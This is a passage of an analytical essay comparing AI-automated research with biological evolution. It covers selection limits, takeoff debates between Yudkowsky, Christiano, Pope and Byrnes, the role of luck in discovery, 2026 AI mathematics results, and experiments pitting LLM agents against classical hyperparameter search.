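Biological evolution searches by blind variation and selection, and it produced the human brain. Writers on AI have used it to argue that machines could overtake people as abruptly as people overtook other apes. Whether that argument holds depends on how closely automated research resembles evolution.

AI-automated research and evolution by mutation and selection are alike in outline. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that these conditions do not specify where the variation comes from or who or what does the selecting. The speed of the process depends largely on such details.

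### Variation and foresight

Most mutations are small, and they occur regardless of whether they would help. AI engineers partly understand what they are changing, so they can predict some effects and, as Boudry and Friederich note, replace a whole design at once. Better predictions raise the share of changes that help, and large replacements can increase the progress each change makes. In Fisher's model, a large random change almost never helps, but a large change in a well-chosen direction can make as much progress in one trial as blind search would make in thousands.

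Engineers lose much of this advantage when they don't understand the system they are working on. Breeders improved crops for millennia without knowing what genes were, and plant scientists still use radiation to cause random mutations and look for useful ones. Boudry and Friederich suggest that AI development could move back towards trial and error if the systems become harder to understand. Evolution also does better than random edits to a genome would. In sexual species, offspring differ from their parents mostly through recombination, which reshuffles gene variants that have already survived in earlier generations.

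Natural selection has no foresight, so a mutation that does harm now tends to disappear even if it is half of an excellent design. The NK model, a standard simulation of evolution, shows how much this can matter. A population starts with one random genome and accumulates helpful mutations until no single change would improve it. If every site in the genome affects fitness independently, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three-quarters of its sites. If every site interacts with every other, the population stops after about ln(3L − 1) helpful mutations, where L is the number of sites. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) calculates that a bacterium with 5 million sites would stop after only about 17. Any further single change would do harm, so the whole genome would look finely tuned, although selection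 had altered only one site in 300,000. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes.

A researcher can get past such a dead end by planning. Suppose a new training method and a new learning rate each hurt performance alone but improve it together. If a blind generator makes each edit once in 300 tries, it makes both together once in 90,000 tries, which would take ten months of five-minute experiments. A researcher who knows the two edits belong together can try them immediately.

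Autoresearch makes little use of this advantage. It keeps only improvements, so if the first steps toward a better result make things worse, the agent has to fit all the steps into one edit. Evolution is slightly less strict, because chance can spread a mildly harmful mutation through a small population.

### Inheritance

A research loop, unlike a genome, can keep a record of its failures. If one of 1,000 possible edits helps, a random search that can repeat failed edits needs 1,000 tries on average, and one that never repeats them needs about 500. Avoiding repeats therefore at most doubles the speed. A larger gain requires using the failures to infer something about untried edits.

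Animals can't pass on through their genes what they learn during their lives, whereas an engineer's discovery can go straight into the next version. Boudry and Friederich also describe companies borrowing ideas from competitors, especially where developers release their models openly, so AI lineages mix more than those of most organisms. If ten laboratories each find one improvement a month, and the improvements are compatible, sharing them gives every laboratory ten a month.

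These differences are also matters of degree. Bacteria often exchange genes between lineages, and many animals teach their young or learn by imitation. AI companies keep secrets, and they typically train a new large model from scratch, so it inherits its predecessors' code and data but not their parameters.

### What selection favours

Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to breeding, in which people select for chosen traits, than to natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants. They are responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would make AI systems selfish and dominating, as natural selection has made many animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have produced docile dogs by controlling which ones reproduce, and that developers likewise decide which AI systems get successors. They add that a domesticated animal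 isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They would also expect selection to be deliberate if AI systems came to design their own successors.

They also consider directed selection more consequential than directed variation, because whoever selects determines what accumulates, even if every mutation is random. That argument concerns where the process goes. Directed selection makes the process faster mainly by concentrating selection on one criterion. Disease, hunger and predators all affect which wild animals survive, which weakens selection on any single trait, but a research loop can accept or reject every candidate on one score.

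Concentration has a drawback when the score is a poor guide to the real aim. Darwin wrote that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", and an evaluator is similarly limited to what it measures. A more flexible evaluator might help. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) points out that large general-purpose models can both produce variations and judge which are interesting enough to explore. But if one model did both, it would be unlikely to propose or select an idea it undervalued.

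### Time, cost and chance

On one processor, autoresearch can run an experiment every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, while a human generation takes 20 years or more. But every organism is a trial, so comparing experiments with generations understates how many trials evolution runs. A millilitre of dense bacterial culture holds about a billion cells, which can divide in half an hour under good conditions, and no laboratory can test a billion training scripts in that time. Bacteria can therefore adapt even if only a tiny fraction of mutations help. A loop whose experiments are full training runs needs a far larger fraction of its changes to help. The time from one AI system to its successor, which matters most in models of takeoff, is also much longer than five minutes.

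Evolution also loses most beneficial mutations. A new mutation starts in one organism, which may die for unrelated reasons. Even in a large population, a mutation that raises reproduction by 2 percent has only about a 4 percent chance of spreading through the population, so it has to arise about 25 times on average before it spreads. A research loop saves an exact copy of each improvement it accepts, so it needs to find each one only once.

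Automated research can miss improvements because of noise. If an edit's true benefit is half the standard deviation of the random difference between two runs, the edit will fail its test 31 percent of the time. A useless edit can also pass with a lucky score, which later edits then have to beat unless someone runs the script again. Natural selection, by contrast, tests surviving variants again in every generation.

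### How much information selection can add

Biologists have tried to quantify evolution's speed by estimating how many bits of information selection can add to a species per generation. If each pair of parents has four offspring and two survive to breed, selection picks half of the offspring, which provides one bit. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit that Worden derived in 1995. Under this limit, a species with *N* offspring per pair gains at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run, shared among all its traits. Sixteen offspring per pair would allow three bits.

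The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a similar limit in 1961. He connected it to J. B. S. Haldane's result that the number of deaths selection needs to spread a variant through a population doesn't depend on the strength of selection. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that the number of deaths exactly measures the information gained. Spreading a variant from one individual in 1,024 to all of them gains ten bits, whether it takes a hundred generations or ten thousand.

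The actual rate can be far below the limit. Worden imagines a new organ that requires 40 bits of design and increases the number of offspring by 20 percent. The chance of it arising all at once is about one in a trillion, so he divides it into ten stages of four bits, each of which increases the number of offspring by 2 percent. At the start of each stage, about one individual in 16 has the right version by chance, and that version needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten stages together take about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting time spent waiting for the right mutations.

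The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains than mutation alone. In his model, each individual has *G* sites that are either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In a random population, that number has a standard deviation of √*G*/2, and breeding only the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. With mutation alone, gains soon fall to about one site per generation as the survivors become alike. Recombination keeps restoring the differences, so gains stay on the order of √*G*, or thousands of sites per generation when *G* is 100 million.

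Worden argues that MacKay's result applies to no living species because it unrealistically assumes that fitness is additive. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, and an eye needs parts that fit together, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. This is a strong objection to MacKay's figure, but it does not establish Worden's own limit, which he concedes he did not derive rigorously.

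*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit, proportional to population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. For an asexual population of 10,000 in which relative fitness has a standard deviation of 10 percent, the formula allows at most about 72 bits per generation, and sexual reproduction can double that. Populations approach this limit only when selection is weak. Strong selection mostly affects how quickly a variant spreads rather than which variant wins, and Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, whose calculations left out chance, found much stricter limits.

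In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites, maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per site. Selection acted weakly on all 1,000 sites at once. A loop that tests one edit at a time would struggle to do this, because it would have to detect each tiny effect separately.

When 20 of 700 experiments in Karpathy's loop succeed, learning whether an experiment passed provides 0.19 bits on average, or about two bits an hour. Roughly speaking, this filter does no better per trial than one generation of natural selection in Worden's account, but each trial takes only five minutes. Any other gains must come from the proposer, which can use a single edit to bring in an idea that other researchers took years to develop.

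### From apes to humans

The best-known takeoff argument based on evolution concerns how suddenly humans pulled ahead of other apes. Yudkowsky makes it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued there that before any extremely capable AI, there would be a slightly less capable one that had already transformed the world almost as much. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky replies in four steps.

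- Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the impact on the world.
- Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so the difference in design must be fairly small.
- A small change in design can therefore make a mind capable in many new areas at once.
- AI developers could come across a change like this, and the system just before it might have had little impact.

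The first step uses impact as a measure of ability, which exaggerates the effect of the change in the brain alone. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools. Nearly all of the present gap in impact arose later, through culture. Yudkowsky accepts that nuclear plants required no new "brainware". He argues that a brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to learn nuclear physics.

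Worden's calculations support the second step. He estimates that all of animal evolution could have put at most about 10 million bits of design into any brain. The human brain expanded rapidly over about 2 million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years. At one bit per generation for the whole body, that allows 100,000 new bits, about 12 kilobytes, and Worden concludes that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new. The looser limit proved by Hledík and colleagues makes this figure less secure. An addendum to Yudkowsky's own paper on such limits, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also reports that a simple simulation of a sexual population was failing to match his result.

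Even if the new design was small, its implications for AI depend on what it consisted of. Worden thinks the brain mostly gained more circuits of the same kinds, which fits with humans having about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion. In AI, that would correspond to a larger model, which developers already know how to build but have to pay for. A new kind of circuit would correspond to a new algorithm, which could arrive suddenly and cost little. The number of neurons can't fully explain human intelligence, since an African elephant has around 250 billion.

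Christiano disputes the inference from apes to AI. He argues that chimpanzees are of little use for technology because evolution was not selecting for usefulness. "Evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", he writes, while other abilities can change abruptly. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

Yudkowsky concedes that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when someone is aiming for it. But he argues that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still shows that somewhere in the space of possible minds a small change leads to a large and broad gain. He calls it an argument from ignorance to assume smooth progress merely because the circumstances differ.

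In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo separates Christiano's claim that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture all along from his claim that developers will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. According to a comment on Ngo's post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture probably existed, since humans evolved somehow. On this view, the disagreement is about whether AI developers would overlook similar changes.

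Developers could overlook an improvement if their tests didn't reward it, as autoresearch's five-minute test doesn't reward changes that help only later. A developer who then ran a longer test would see a sudden jump. Christiano's reply is therefore convincing for abilities that developers measure and reward, but weaker for abilities they don't yet know how to test.

### Whether engineers take evolution's place

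Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison at an earlier point. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he defines the analogy by three features: an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without the search continuing to run. He doesn't expect all three to hold for AGI.

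Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, learning during a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's behaviour corresponds to the trained model's. He notes that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without breeding generations of flying machines, and that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms directly.

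Byrnes also explains that automated search is the better method when candidates take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to design. A program that labels images meets both conditions, and at a thousand runs a second, a search could test it 600 million times in a week. But one run of a learning algorithm can occupy a large cluster of computers for weeks, and the algorithm's basic principles are fairly simple, so it meets neither condition.

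Coding agents can automate the search without making it blind. An agent that reads papers, forms a hypothesis and edits a training script is doing what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach. If its edits are no better than random ones, it is closer to mutation, and its cost per trial becomes a serious problem. So we can't use either analogy to determine how directed AI research is, because we need to know that before we can choose between them.

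### Learning that died with the learner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) offers another explanation for the rise of humans. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in AI capabilities, which its proponents often illustrate with human evolution. Pope argues that nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update to the genome. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

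On this account, humans pulled ahead when they began to pass on substantial knowledge, without any sudden improvement in the brain. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their compute into one large run instead of spreading it over millions of small runs and then deleting the results. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more compute than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier runs combined would have used only 11 percent as much compute as the latest, so recovering everything learned in them would add little.

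Pope's figures are very rough, since they treat an update in one brain as worth at least as much as a generation of selection. Animals also pass on more of what they learn than he describes, through teaching, imitation and altering their surroundings. Yet only humans developed cumulative technology on a large scale, so culture may have needed some further ingredient, such as complex language. If so, we don't know whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. Pope says that his conclusion, that evolution is no evidence at all about AI progress, depends on our understanding what caused the human case, which we understand only partly.

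AI systems also waste some learning in the way Pope describes. An agent may work out why an edit failed, but that insight disappears when the session ends unless the agent writes it down or developers train a later model on it. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (January 2025), Byrnes looked for AI that could generate ideas, select among them and accumulate the results without limit. He judged that public models did not yet combine these abilities to any significant degree. Autoresearch, released 14 months later, does all three within one training script, although the agent's own parameters never change.

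Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities, but he expects a less abrupt change than the one culture brought about. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* asks why such feedback would not also speed up progress by orders of magnitude, a question we can't answer by looking at human evolution.

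Takeoff arguments of this kind usually start from a property of evolution and end with the conclusion that AI will have that property too, because AI development is similar enough. The conclusion depends mostly on the claim of similarity, which has the least support. No one has established when selection for intelligence became strong in our ancestors, or how much of their success came from individual intelligence instead of culture. Evolution shows that blind search can produce general intelligence, and the human case makes it plausible that modest changes can have very large effects. But evolution provides no reliable estimate of how often AI researchers will find such changes, or how fast AI will improve afterwards.

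### Testing and variety

Two lessons from evolution apply no matter how well directed the proposals are. The first is that candidates still need testing. Suppose 90 percent of a proposer's changes help, and it makes 20 changes without testing any. The chance that all 20 help is only about 12 percent, and without tests the proposer can't tell which ones to remove. Although aircraft designers have an excellent theory of flight, Boudry and Friederich describe aircraft as partly the product of trial and error.

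The other is that a population that loses its variety stops finding new things. Hledík and colleagues note that selection stronger than some optimum brings faster gains at first but smaller gains in the long run, in genetic algorithms as well as in plants and animals. Suppose one breeder keeps the best 1 percent of each generation and another keeps the best half. In the first generation, the strict breeder gains 2.7 standard deviations and the lenient one 0.8. If the standard deviation then halves each generation under strict selection and shrinks by 5 percent under lenient selection, the lenient breeder is ahead by the eighth generation. In the end, the lenient breeder gains 16 of the original standard deviations and the strict one 5.3.

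Autoresearch selects more strictly than either breeder because it keeps only one script. All its variety must come from the agent's next proposal, so an agent that keeps returning to the same few ideas can stop the search while good ideas remain untried.

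## Whether important discoveries come down to luck

Engineers can plan ahead, cross dead ends and copy other people's designs, and evolution can do little of this. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong no later than November 2011, grants all these advantages. They help people improve things they already partly understand. But for ideas that nobody has imagined yet, the post argues, intelligence and evolution "both rely on dumb luck". As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

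- Large gains in intelligence need ideas that nobody can anticipate.
- Greater intelligence doesn't raise the hit rate for such ideas.
- Smarter researchers therefore need not find them any faster.

The post also compares intelligence to a searchlight. A smarter mind has a brighter light, but the next discovery may also lie further away, and an intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distances. For example, suppose each discovery makes a system's proposals 20 percent more likely to succeed, but the next discovery would take 30 percent more tries at the same level of skill. The wait between discoveries then grows by about 8 percent each time, even though the system keeps getting better. Swapping the two figures makes the wait shrink by about 8 percent each time.

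The searchlight comparison is more plausible than the claim that discovery is dumb luck. It implies that intelligence helps, as a brighter light would, which could not be true if discovery were pure chance. Whether intelligence helps enough depends on quantities that someone would have to measure.

### Ideas that nobody can predict

Some large gains in AI came from work that wasn't meant to advance it. Companies developed graphics processors for video games in the 1990s, and those chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. Other gains needed no surprising idea. Much of the progress in language models came from training larger ones on more data. One commenter on the LessWrong post replied that a lot of innovation is engineering based on careful analysis of known physical laws, and another that a system could improve simply by running faster. According to the post, a definite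 answer would require knowing how much progress depends on unforeseen discoveries and how much on development within known concepts, but it gives no estimate of either.

The claim that intelligence doesn't raise the hit rate is harder to defend. People may be able to improve their odds of finding an idea even though nobody can describe it in advance. A geologist doesn't know what lies under a particular hill but still drills in better places than someone who picks spots on a map at random. A commenter made a similar point about calculating the ten-billionth digit of pi. Someone patient could work through the calculation, while someone intelligent would figure out how to get the digit from a desktop computer in about a minute. The commenter wrote that calling both "dumb luck" treats discovery too much as a black box.

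The post's discussion of Einstein also undermines this premise. It says he was lucky to be born after earlier discoveries had laid the groundwork for his. If earlier discoveries make later ones more likely, someone who knows more of them should have better odds.

Another commenter thought it obvious that more innovation happens where scientists are more numerous, have higher IQs and more time for research, and are better connected. More scientists with more time would produce more discoveries even if each were pure luck, because they make more tries. Higher IQs and better connections count more against the luck argument, because they could make each try more likely to succeed, but the commenter offered no data to separate these effects. The reply does expose a gap in the luck argument, whose conclusion holds only if the rate of tries is also fixed. A system that makes a thousand times as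 many tries at the same hit rate will find ideas a thousand times as often.

A more sceptical commenter observed that some universities now have more scientists than there were at any point in the 19th century, yet people don't constantly produce ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. This is evidence that discoveries become harder to find, but it isn't evidence about whether a better scientist has better odds at a given level of difficulty.

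### Blind variation in human creativity

A psychological theory lends the luck argument some support. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. Simonton, who has championed the theory since the 1980s, reviews its later development in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022).

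As with mutation, "blind" doesn't have to mean random in the everyday sense. Simonton once equated the two but now considers that a mistake. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term never became common.

Simonton's current version describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The initial probability *p* is how readily the idea comes to mind, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how well its creator knew its usefulness beforehand. The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea.

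- Creativity is (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so a creative idea must be original, useful and surprising.
- Sightedness is *p* × *u* × *v*, so a fully sighted idea comes to mind at once, works, and was certain to work.

Applying the quadratic formula scores 1 for sightedness and 0 for creativity. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. Simonton's example of an informed guess is James Watson's work on how the four bases of DNA pair up. Watson knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so each had a *v* of about a quarter.

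On this theory the most creative ideas are necessarily blind, largely because the definition of creativity includes surprise. Simonton admits that the theory can seem tautological for this reason. The formula also leaves plenty of room for skill. Suppose one of 100 candidate ideas works and an expert can rule out 90 of the others. The expert's *v* for each remaining idea rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the hit rate rises tenfold. If nothing else changes, the successful idea's creativity falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. An idea can therefore count as highly creative and mostly blind even if its creator searched ten times as efficiently as someone guessing.

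The theory's most relevant prediction is the equal-odds rule, which holds that a creator's success rate is unrelated to the number of attempts they make. If so, prolific people have more successes only because they make more attempts. Several studies have challenged the rule, and Simonton now thinks it was misleading to extend Campbell's theory from individual thoughts to finished works. Even if the rule is right, more capable researchers could still have a higher success rate, because the rule compares people by output rather than ability.

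Critics of the theory argue that creative ideas are guided from the start. Simonton fairly answers that many of them never define "guided", but Gabora (2013) raises an objection that doesn't depend on the definition. It argues that each of Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* affected the criteria for judging the next, so the sketches were not variants competing under one standard. A creator who works this way learns what to look for during the search. Autoresearch can't do this because its scoring method never changes, but an agent that could revise its question after a surprising failure might.

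### When the objective misleads

Pursuing a goal directly can be worse than ignoring it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had a simple compass that pointed towards the goal and six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls. One version of the search favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. Another, called novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robots finished far from where others had, using an archive of past finishing points. A third version picked networks at random.

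| Maze | Favouring novelty | Favouring closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one of them scores well, while a robot on the real route scores worse until it has gone a long way round, so selection for closeness discards the robots that are making progress. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed only about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for selection for closeness.

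Directed selection can do worse than random choice if its objective is bad. Suppose a laboratory scores 100 proposals and keeps the one with the highest score, and both the scores and the proposals' true values follow normal distributions. The winner's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its true value is above the mean by 2.5 standard deviations times the correlation between score and value. With a correlation of 0.5, the laboratory gains an average of 1.25 standard deviations compared with choosing at random. With a correlation of −0.2, it loses 0.5, or nearly 0.8 if it selects from 10,000 proposals.

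Random selection solved the hard maze in only four runs, so the maze results are not good evidence for luck, though they are sometimes taken that way. Novelty search is directed towards places that no robot has reached, and it keeps a record of where robots have been. Lehman and Stanley also helped it by choosing a robot's finishing point as the measure of novelty, because an enclosed maze has a limited number of places to finish and one of them is the goal. When two walls were removed, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside, and any advantage novelty search had was small enough to be due to chance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* reports that the method also beat goal-seeking on a wide variety of randomly generated problems, so the effect isn't limited to one maze.

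All three versions used the same blind mutations and differed only in selection. None had a proposer that could look at a map of the maze and find a way around the dead end, which is the advantage an intelligent researcher is supposed to have. The experiment does show that a capable search with a poor score can do as badly as one with no score.

The LessWrong post makes a related suggestion, that human distraction and irrationality help discovery by leading people away from where the evidence points. A commenter asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't recognise this and investigate such paths as often as was worthwhile. For instance, an AI system could reserve a tenth of its experiments for ideas it considers unlikely to work.

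### A counterexample among 10^49 candidates

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are a better test of whether AI can find something unexpected in a very large space. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It holds that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. In July 2026 Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, helped find a three-variable map for which this is false.

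The map can be undone near every point, yet it sends three different points to the same place. The first property requires a quantity called the Jacobian determinant to be constant. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains that the determinant of a map like this could contain terms up to degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients all have to cancel. The map's three polynomials, each in three variables and of degree at most seven, have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao judged that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

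Counting the candidates supports this. The published map has 16 terms, with whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12. Even someone who knew both facts in advance would have more than 10^49 maps to test, which would take a computer around 10^33 years at a billion maps per second. Many other counterexamples may be among them, so the count doesn't give the odds of finding one at random, but blind sampling looks hopeless unless counterexamples are extraordinarily common.

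Selection alone couldn't have produced the counterexample, because a map with a few wrong coefficients is not a counterexample. The proposer needed some kind of knowledge. Tao explains geometrically how the map could have arisen. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear polynomial and a quadratic one. Multiplying the two parts therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and restricting this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional slice gives the counterexample.

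This explanation came after the discovery, and Fable may have taken a different route. Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason why one kind of slice works when others don't, and calls it a "miracle". Some of the discovery may have been luck, but the search was limited to a tiny, well-chosen part of the space.

### Breadth, patience and the unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős used a square grid to produce slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The model replaced the square grid with grids built from richer number systems in many dimensions,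 and projected them onto the plane. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which collects the reactions of nine mathematicians, Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the disproof. A good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the old construction, and know enough number theory to see that existing results would complete it. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four, and a discovery by that person would look like luck to everyone else. A system that knows most of mathematics and will pursue approaches that are unlikely to work is much more likely to meet all four conditions, so some apparent luck in human research is a shortage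 of people with the right combination of knowledge and interests.

Patience mattered as much as knowledge. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. An AI system can make such attempts anyway. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimates that the successful run used at most two million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and cost less than $100. The model's advantage was therefore partly that each attempt cost little.

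The mathematician Tim Gowers first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and eventually "getting lucky", though he added that this might not be what happened. He also suggests measuring how far from obvious a proof is by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities.

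A hint carries more information when it is more surprising. "Look for a counterexample" carries one bit for someone who thinks a conjecture has a one in two chance of being false, and four bits for someone who thinks the chance is one in 16. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. According to Understanding AI, another researcher later found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove it if given a small hint. The internal model did so without a hint, so it apparently generated that information itself.

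OpenAI later reran its models on the problem with different amounts of computation, and the internal model succeeded about half the time when given the most. This is the best evidence that the result wasn't a fluke. The first result drew attention because it was a success, so it could have been one lucky attempt among many, but the later runs don't have that bias.

Rybin's comparison of two ways to use extra computation, longer attempts and more attempts, is also hard to reconcile with pure luck. If each attempt were an independent draw with a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 19 percent of the time. Rybin finds that doubling the length of a single attempt raises the success rate by more than making extra attempts does. The models must therefore be directing the later part of an attempt using what they worked out earlier in it.

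This result partly supports both the sceptics and their critics. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It solved a famous problem with known tools, which counts against the premise that large gains need ideas nobody can anticipate. But because the tools were known, the result is a weak test of how well AI finds entirely new ideas.

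### The missing failures and the price of a test

OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems but didn't say how many, so nobody can calculate a hit rate across problems. A 50 percent success rate on one problem, chosen because the model had solved it, is weak evidence of how the model does on the others. People also seldom publish failures. One exception is *LLMs and Napkin Problems* (Mitra, 2026), which reports that GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, could not solve a couple of open problems from old papers on network algorithms.

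Rybin puts the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation, solves a minor open problem in one attempt at about 0.4 percent. This could mean that the model has that chance on every problem, in which case 250 attempts at one problem would have a 63 percent chance of solving it. Or it could mean that the model can solve one problem in 250 and will never solve the rest. Rybin thinks the second is closer to the truth, but says more experiments are needed. If the second is right, trying a great many problems can solve some of them, but repeated attempts at one particular problem will probably fail. How much such attempts would speed up AI progress therefore depends on whether progress requires a few specific breakthroughs or can come from any of thousands of possible improvements.

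A low success rate is also much less of a problem in mathematics than in AI research. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day as the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the new map with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step. By contrast, a new method for training large models may need a full training run before anyone knows whether it works. If each run costs $1 million and one method in 250 works, finding a successful one costs $250 million on average.

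Smaller runs would cost less but be less trustworthy, because a short training run is only a proxy for a long one, unlike a correct proof, which is exactly what the mathematician wanted. A laboratory that relies on short runs to save money can get stuck, like the robots that stopped in a dead end close to the goal.

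## Experiments comparing AI proposals with random and classical search

AI systems have found mathematical results that blind guessing would almost certainly have missed, but we can't infer from a few striking successes how much an AI's proposals add in ordinary research. A research loop can do well because its proposals are better than those of other methods, because it started from a better design, or because it had more tries. An experiment can separate these explanations only if every method gets the same starting point, the same kinds of change to choose from and the same budget. Most such experiments date from 2026, and nearly all used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

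### Tuning Karpathy's training script

Ferreira and colleagues made the comparison closest to real AI research, using the autoresearch script. They ran nine search methods three times each, with 24 hours of training time per run. Eight could change only the 14 settings that random search varied, while the ninth, a coding agent like Karpathy's, could rewrite any part of the script.

Of the four classical methods, all but random search use earlier scores to choose the next trial. The best of these three, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), looks for values that are common among good trials and rare among bad ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws each trial from a probability distribution centred on its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution as scores come in. These three methods contain no knowledge of neural networks, but they favour settings that have worked so far. With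 only 14 settings to vary, scores alone can guide a search quite well.

Most of the language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and did badly in the fixed search space. One agent read the record of earlier trials and chose the next 14 values. It ended at 0.9904 (lower is better), hardly better than the starting score of about 0.991 and worse than both random search (0.9873) and TPE (0.9768). The agent ran out of memory in only 1 percent of its trials, but it varied the settings about one-eighth as much as random search did, so it stayed close to where it started.

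The agent that could edit code did better. With Qwen it reached 0.9814, although classical methods found equally good settings about four times as fast. With Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, it reached 0.9770, nearly the same as TPE. Better models also wrote code that crashed less often. The smallest Qwen model ran out of memory in 19 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

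Ferreira and colleagues concluded that classical methods consistently beat language-model agents in a fixed search space, and that letting the agents edit code narrowed the gap but did not close it. In May 2026 they published an update with newer models, more runs, and a caveat about having relied on three runs per method.

| Method | First results | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.9738 |
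| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.9753 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.9755 |
| Agent choosing 14 settings, Claude Opus 4.6 | none reported | 0.9757 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.9774 |

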